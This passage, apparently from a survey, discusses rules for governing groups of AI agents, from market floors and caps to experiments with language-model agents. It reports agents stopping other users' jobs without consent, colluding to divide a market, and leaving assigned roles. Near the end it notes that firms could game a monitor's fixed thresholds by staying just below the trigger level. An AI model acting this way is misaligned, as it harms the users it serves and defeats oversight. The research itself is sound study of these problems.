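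In the two-firm market, the floor of 54 units per firm is best for buyers but leaves the firms with no profit. If the firms have any fixed cost, they can't both stay, and a monopoly would leave buyers worse off than having no floor. If the governor knows how much profit each firm needs to stay, it can choose the highest floor L at which each firm's profit, L · (108 − 2L), is at least that amount.

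| Profit each firm needs to stay | Highest floor per firm | Price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 12 | 5,832 |
| 400 | 50 | 20 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 42.1 | 35.7 | 3,550 |
| 1,296 | 36 | 48 | 2,592 |

In the last row, the firms and their buyers could move to an exchange without a floor, where each firm would earn 1,296. The governor then can't do more for the buyers than the market already does. The firms would choose to stay under a cap of 27, so exit restrains a governor only when its objective differs from the agents' goals and the agents can move elsewhere.

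### What more durable rules cost

A governor can choose rules that work for a wide range of behaviour. The cap of 27 is an example, because both firms will produce exactly 27 units at any unit cost up to 39. The governor doesn't have to forecast anything or learn from the firms, so they can't mislead it. But such a rule is less well suited to the firms' actual costs. If a unit costs 36, the cap raises joint profit from 1,568 to 1,620, while a governor who knew the cost could raise it to 1,764 with a cap of 21.

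A regulator can also plan for substitution. Santiago exempted newer cars with catalytic converters from its driving ban, and a study reviewed by Guerra and Reyes found significantly fewer old, dirty cars there than elsewhere in Chile. Drivers still avoided the ban, but by buying cleaner cars. Exemptions of this kind favour people who can afford a new car.

Changing rules more slowly gives agents time to settle. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026) describes a market for network capacity in a data centre, where bidding programs could keep reacting to one another's prices. The system limits how often they may update their strategies and smooths the prices they learn from. Prices settled quickly in experiments, but the paper gives no guarantee that they will for every kind of learner.

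Waiting longer between rule changes can make a planner take much longer to reach a good result. Karten and colleagues' planner did much better with long tax years than with short ones, but the run with 128-step years lasted 6,000 steps, while the run with 8-step years lasted only 310. The planner changed taxes a similar number of times in both runs, 47 in the longer one and 39 in the shorter, but the better result took 19 times as long. At one step per day, the longer run would take more than 16 years. In 310 steps, a planner that waited 128 steps each time could have changed taxes only twice.

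A governor that never changes its rules can also lose its agents. *AI-Farol* (2026) simulates a bar whose customers learn to stay away when it is crowded. When the bar didn't adapt, average attendance fell to 0.10 for one type of learning customer and 0.42 for another. When the bar also learned by trial and error, attendance was 8.56 and 4.50. But two bars that adapted by forecasting averaged only 2.11 and 0.16 with the first type, so the benefit of adapting depends on how well the method suits the customers.

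A platform can deter false identities by charging a fee for each account. In the capped market, a second account earns firm 1 an extra 182, so a fee above 182 removes the incentive even if the platform doesn't know who owns which account. But honest firms also have to pay the fee for their only account, and a firm with an old factory that earns 144 would leave. Checking identities instead spares small firms this fee, but somebody has to run the checks, and owners have to give up some privacy. Reid and colleagues list identity standards for AI agents among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. A single company can keep a register of its own agents, and a marketplace can require one from its members, but open environments have no central authority to maintain one.

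## Experiments with governed groups of language-model agents

A governor can write rules directly into a language-model agent's instructions with almost no effort, whereas fines require inspectors and caps require a platform that can enforce them. Researchers have therefore tested how much instructions alone achieve when agents interfere with one another, and what monitoring, sanctions and platform changes add.

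### Competition for shared computing power

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server. Each agent handles one kind of task, such as images or code, and does it better with more computing power. The server has 20 units of computing power, and each agent may request between 2 and 8. If the requests add up to a total T above 20, the server multiplies each request by (20/T)². Each agent therefore gets 4 units if all five request 4, but only 2 if all five request 8.

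This is a social dilemma. If four agents each request 4, the fifth gets 8 × (20/24)² ≈ 5.6 by requesting 8, while each of the others gets only 2.8. Requesting 8 is the best choice whatever the others do, so self-interested agents end up with half of what they could have had.

The researchers tested each of three prompts in three five-round runs. The agents wasted less capacity when the prompt prioritized avoiding an overload, or set no priority, than when it prioritized their own task. But they overloaded the server under all three prompts. Some agents kept making large requests and left the others to cut back.

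Self-interest explains the overloads when the prompt puts the agent's own task first, but not when it puts avoiding an overload first, because five agents with that priority could avoid one by each requesting 4. The agents may have ignored the priority or misjudged what the others would request, and three repetitions are too few to tell which.

In another experiment, three agents with identical jobs queued for a processor. The processor was cheap for only 20 hours, and the jobs needed 30 hours in total. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When moving another agent was free, the first and third agents tended to promote each other until the second could no longer afford to finish. With a fee of $80, they stopped promoting each other sooner, and an agent was left unable to finish in fewer runs.

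Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents keep to a role when nothing enforces it. In a simulated warehouse, one agent picks items from the shelves and a faster one packs them. The packer often has nothing to do and loses points while it waits. As the packer, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to picking in nine of ten runs, while GPT-4o mini never did. The researchers count every switch as a failure, but the prompt didn't forbid switching, and a warehouse operator might well want an idle packer to help. GPT-4o mini may have kept to its role only because it failed to detect the opportunity to switch.

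### One agent per user or one for everyone

Prompts in those experiments told the agents what to maximise, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave agents ordinary requests from different users that competed for a shared resource. The study compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves all users, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios and up to five models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max), normally with 20 runs of each scenario per arrangement.

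The table gives results for the two Claude models when team members could send each other messages. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the best possible. The third shows how often the clinic booked an urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the displaced patient.

| Shared resource | Team (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | Coordinator (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget for research jobs | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
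| Time to test and merge code before a release | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did, and it did better than the team with every model tested in this setting.

Few of these results look like agents putting their own users first. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. An agent that cared only about its own user would have started that user's jobs. Agents running on the GPT models and Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and none for Opus 5 agents. Runs with such interference usually scored higher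 than runs of the same scenario without it, because the score measures the value of finished work regardless of consent. A platform that judged its agents by this score would encourage them to cancel one another's jobs.

Telling the agents what the system needed closed much of the gap. In the computing task, the researchers added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight users then beat the coordinator, even when the lead could only give advice. In the merging task, Opus 5 agents did about as well with only the release manager's list of priorities as with a lead. In the clinic, three instructions about booking raised the teams' success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. This is above the coordinator's result, but the coordinator didn't have those instructions, which might have helped it too.

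The personal assistants allow a comparison between norms and regimentation. House rules against overriding other users and checking out early helped the Claude teams somewhat, but agents still overrode each other. Part of the problem was timing. The agent that placed the order had been sent the user's request in at least 94% of cases, but had seen the message before ordering in only 47% to 67%. The researchers therefore made the platform block checkout until the agent had read its messages. They then reran team episodes that had failed before, with the results below.

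| Change | Opus 5 honoured the request | Sonnet 5 honoured the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

The block worked without changing any agent's goals. Allowing only one agent to check out restricts the group far more, but it did not help with the request, because that agent could still order before reading it.

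### Agents that reason alike

Copies of one model can also fail together because they reach the same conclusion at the same time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each send a job to service A, send it to service B or wait. A group completes the maximum of eight jobs if at least six agents choose A and at least two choose B. If each agent independently chose A with the same optimal probability and B otherwise, the group would complete 7.4 jobs on average.

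For five models, groups of agents left capacity unused even when they could see a record of past successes. Agents then received a number to use in their choice, either one shared by the whole group or a different one for each agent. In two models, Sol and Gemini, agents chose each service about equally often overall in both versions, but groups whose agents had different numbers did much better. The loss therefore came from agents making the same choice at the same time, and a governor could reduce it without changing their goals.

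*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found a similar effect in a road game where everyone received the same forecast of what other drivers would do. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per trip, but none of the AI agents did. In one set of mixed groups, people averaged 44 minutes per trip and agents averaged 80. A governor that publishes a traffic forecast changes what agents observe, and that can be enough to make copies of one model all choose the same route.

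### A written prohibition and monitored sanctions

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared stated rules with enforced ones in a two-good version of the two-firm market. Each firm makes one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. The price of each good is 100 minus half its total output. In an earlier experiment, language models divided this market, each specialising in the good it made more cheaply.

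GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, each paired with itself and with the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 times under each of three regimes, for a total of 90 runs per regime. One regime had no governor. In another, the prompt included a "constitution" that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. It also included a warning that the firms might be monitored, but breaking the rules brought no penalty.

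The third regime enforced its rules as follows:

1. A program checks each round for signs of coordination, such as a firm concentrating on one good.
2. A firm that triggers the program first gets a warning.
3. If the signs persist, the firm pays a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, depending on its record, and at least $200.
4. Further violations can lead to suspension from the market for several rounds.
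5. Two clean rounds earn a credit that reduces the penalty.

Every round, each firm received a notice of its own status and its rival's. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | No governor | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Monitoring and sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings. The prohibition had mixed effects, lowering the score of paired Grok-4 Fast firms from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising that of GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.93 to 3.60.

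The firms seem to have changed course after a warning or fine rather than in anticipation of one. If the expected fine had outweighed the gain from the start, as in the deterrence condition, the governor would have had little to punish. But it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one sanction.

The firms may also have been following advice. Notices to firms under review or paying penalties told them to "diversify across commodities", which lowers the score. The written prohibition never changed and gave no such feedback. Testing a fourth regime, with the notices but no fines, would show how much the fines mattered.

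A more serious problem is that the score measures specialisation instead of prices. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the good it produces more cheaply and 27 of the other, and both prices are about 63. If each acts as a monopolist in the good it produces more cheaply, it makes 60 units and the price is 70. But firms in the earlier experiment often settled at roughly 80 units of one and 5 of the other. The price is then 57.5, so buyers pay less than under competition, yet this outcome would score as severe collusion.

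The reported profits don't resolve the question. The paper's measure of excess profit compares the firms' total for a whole run with the competitive profit for one round. Without a governor, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, which competing firms would earn in about 27.6 rounds. They therefore did better than competing firms would have only if the runs lasted fewer than 28 rounds, and at least one run reached round 25. The experiment gives good evidence that enforced rules with feedback changed what these models produced, but little evidence that buyers gained.

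Huang and colleagues looked at prices directly, in a market where three sellers with a unit cost of 10 could exchange messages. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs when the prompt simply told the sellers to maximise profit, in none when it also advised them to value long-term returns, and in three when it added a description of the seller as patient and focused on the long term.

### Models that pay for rewards and punishments

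The governor in the Cournot experiment was a separate program, but other experiments let the agents do the enforcing. These grew out of tests such as GovSim (2024), in which agents share a resource that they could use up. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes GovSim's finding that smaller models often took too much for the resource to last, and notes that GovSim's agents couldn't spend anything to punish or reward one another.

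Their own experiment adds that option. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens, joins a group with or without sanctions, and chooses how much to put in its group's pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, although the group as a whole makes a net gain of 0.6. Members of the group with sanctions can then spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

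The researchers ran most models five times and compared them with people who had played a similar game in 2006. The table shows some of the results.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
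| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Punishment helped people sustain contributions, but the threat of it can hardly explain why Llama or GPT-4o contributed, since their groups rarely or never used it. Rewards may have helped if they went mainly to the agents that contributed most. Rewards alone couldn't make the group richer, because each one only moved a token from one agent to another.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason cooperate less. Their evidence comes from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini models in early 2025, and two of the five versions were run only once. The prompts also didn't specify what the agents should maximise. An agent that contributed nothing may have assumed it should maximise its own tokens, and one that contributed everything may have assumed the group's total mattered. The differences between models could therefore reflect how they interpret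 the task as much as how they handle conflicting goals.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested punishment by running a public goods game with and without it. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any of the model sizes tested. The agents were willing to pay to punish others, but they punished the wrong targets. Retaliation doesn't explain this, because punishment received in one round had almost no correlation with punishment given in the next, and the models that mistargeted most did so from the first round. The sanction's name didn't explain it either, as tests with four different names showed.

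These agents had trouble working out whom to punish, which is a more basic problem than the one economists worry about, that agents will leave punishment to others. Köster and colleagues' berry-eating agents also needed practice before they learned whom to punish, and language models in a short game get very little. On this evidence, a governor shouldn't expect groups of language models to police themselves just because they can fine one another.

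### Making one agent responsible

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams whose members had no conflicting goals. A manager agent divided a programming task among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. The researchers compared each team with a single agent on the same task, using five Claude models and about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up.

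One task was to build a program that decides which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the patients have sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Even a perfect program can't do both, because catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which raises the average to at least $1,445. An average of $1,000 allows only 14 treatments, enough for half of the cases.

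The teams favored saving money more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender, teams recommended more misinformation than single agents. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A small gap on one task is therefore a poor guide to the gap on another, and more capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps.

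Several plausible remedies failed to close the gap reliably:

- Agents reviewed one another's code, even with instructions to look for safety problems.
- The whole team shared a group chat, which helped two models partially on the sepsis task.
- The prompt told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system.

Making one coder the safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work also worked better, though less consistently. The share of cases that the sepsis teams caught rose by an average of 26 points with a safety lead, 15 with the specification and 32 with both. A single agent's share was 24 points higher than an ordinary team's. Teams with both measures came close to the single-agent result on both tasks for every model except Opus 4.6, which still trailed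 by 8 points on the recommender.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed missed cases and tried to fix them. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The safety lead made them more common, but the specification didn't and seems to have worked instead by making each coder more cautious. The link was weaker on the recommender task, where only Opus 4.7 showed it consistently.

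Since the agents shared a goal, this is evidence about the division of responsibility, and a safety lead might have less effect on agents with competing owners. The comparison also uses the single agent's balance between lives and costs as the correct standard. A governor who wanted to stay within the budget would conclude from the same results that the safety lead made the outcome worse.

Longer rules can also make an agent worse at its job. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) gave a single agent simulated healthcare administration tasks, each preceded by a governance procedure of about 5,200 characters. A less capable model's average score fell from 0.431 to 0.393. A single sentence telling the model to check that its changes had been saved raised the score to 0.590, although it fully completed only four of 20 tasks, up from two.

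The procedure had mixed effects on more capable models. With the procedure, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10 of 25 requests for insurers to approve treatment in advance, up from 6 without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved on these requests, but got worse at a related task in which the agent reviews cases for the insurer. Two other leading models barely changed. Opus 4.8 completed 17 of the 25 requests when given a description of what the relevant policy required for a finished case. But on care management, the general procedure did better than the specific description, 56% to 40%. The samples are small, and Johnson and Naimi call their results exploratory, but the results suggest that a governor should test a rule against having no rule before adding it to every agent's prompt.

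### Limits of the experiments

Most of the agents in these studies have whatever goal the prompt gives them. Adding a patient personality to the sellers' prompt changed how often prices stayed high, so a high rate of collusion may reflect the prompt more than the model. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* proposes a stricter standard, under which an agent has its own objective only if it can pursue that objective against the interests of other agents or the system. A team of coders working on one product doesn't meet this standard. Paliskara and colleagues' agents come closer, because each one serves a different user.

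A model may also recognise a textbook game and repeat the textbook answer. In the public goods experiment, agents whose cooperation collapsed were 32 percentage points more likely than cooperative ones to justify their choices with the Nash equilibrium. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold the game as a story for Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, and both models behaved much as before. The exact wording is therefore less likely to explain the results, but a model can also recognise the game in a story.

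The clearest way to tell whether a problem comes from conflicting goals or a lack of competence is to remove the conflict and see whether the problem remains. The server agents still caused overloads when the prompt put the system first, and the coding teams did worse than a single agent although their goals did not conflict. In both cases, better incentives alone would probably not have solved the problem. The Cournot experiment did not include a comparable test, such as instructing the firms to maximise the buyers' gain.

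The groups are also small, ranging from two firms to a clinic with agents for at most 52 patients, and most consist of copies of a single model. Real markets mix models and owners, which could make agents less likely to crowd onto the same option but could also make it harder for them to agree. In the Cournot experiment, mixed pairs behaved much like identical ones, but that result doesn't establish what would happen in a market of hundreds of firms. Larger experiments require a lot of computation. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once each with teams of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the units of text a model processes).

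Short experiments also give agents little time to find ways around a rule. The program that watched the Cournot firms used fixed thresholds, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms could learn to game them. A firm could, for example, stay just below the level of specialisation that triggers a warning. The firms had at most a few dozen rounds to learn such a tactic, while a pricing agent on a real marketplace could have months.
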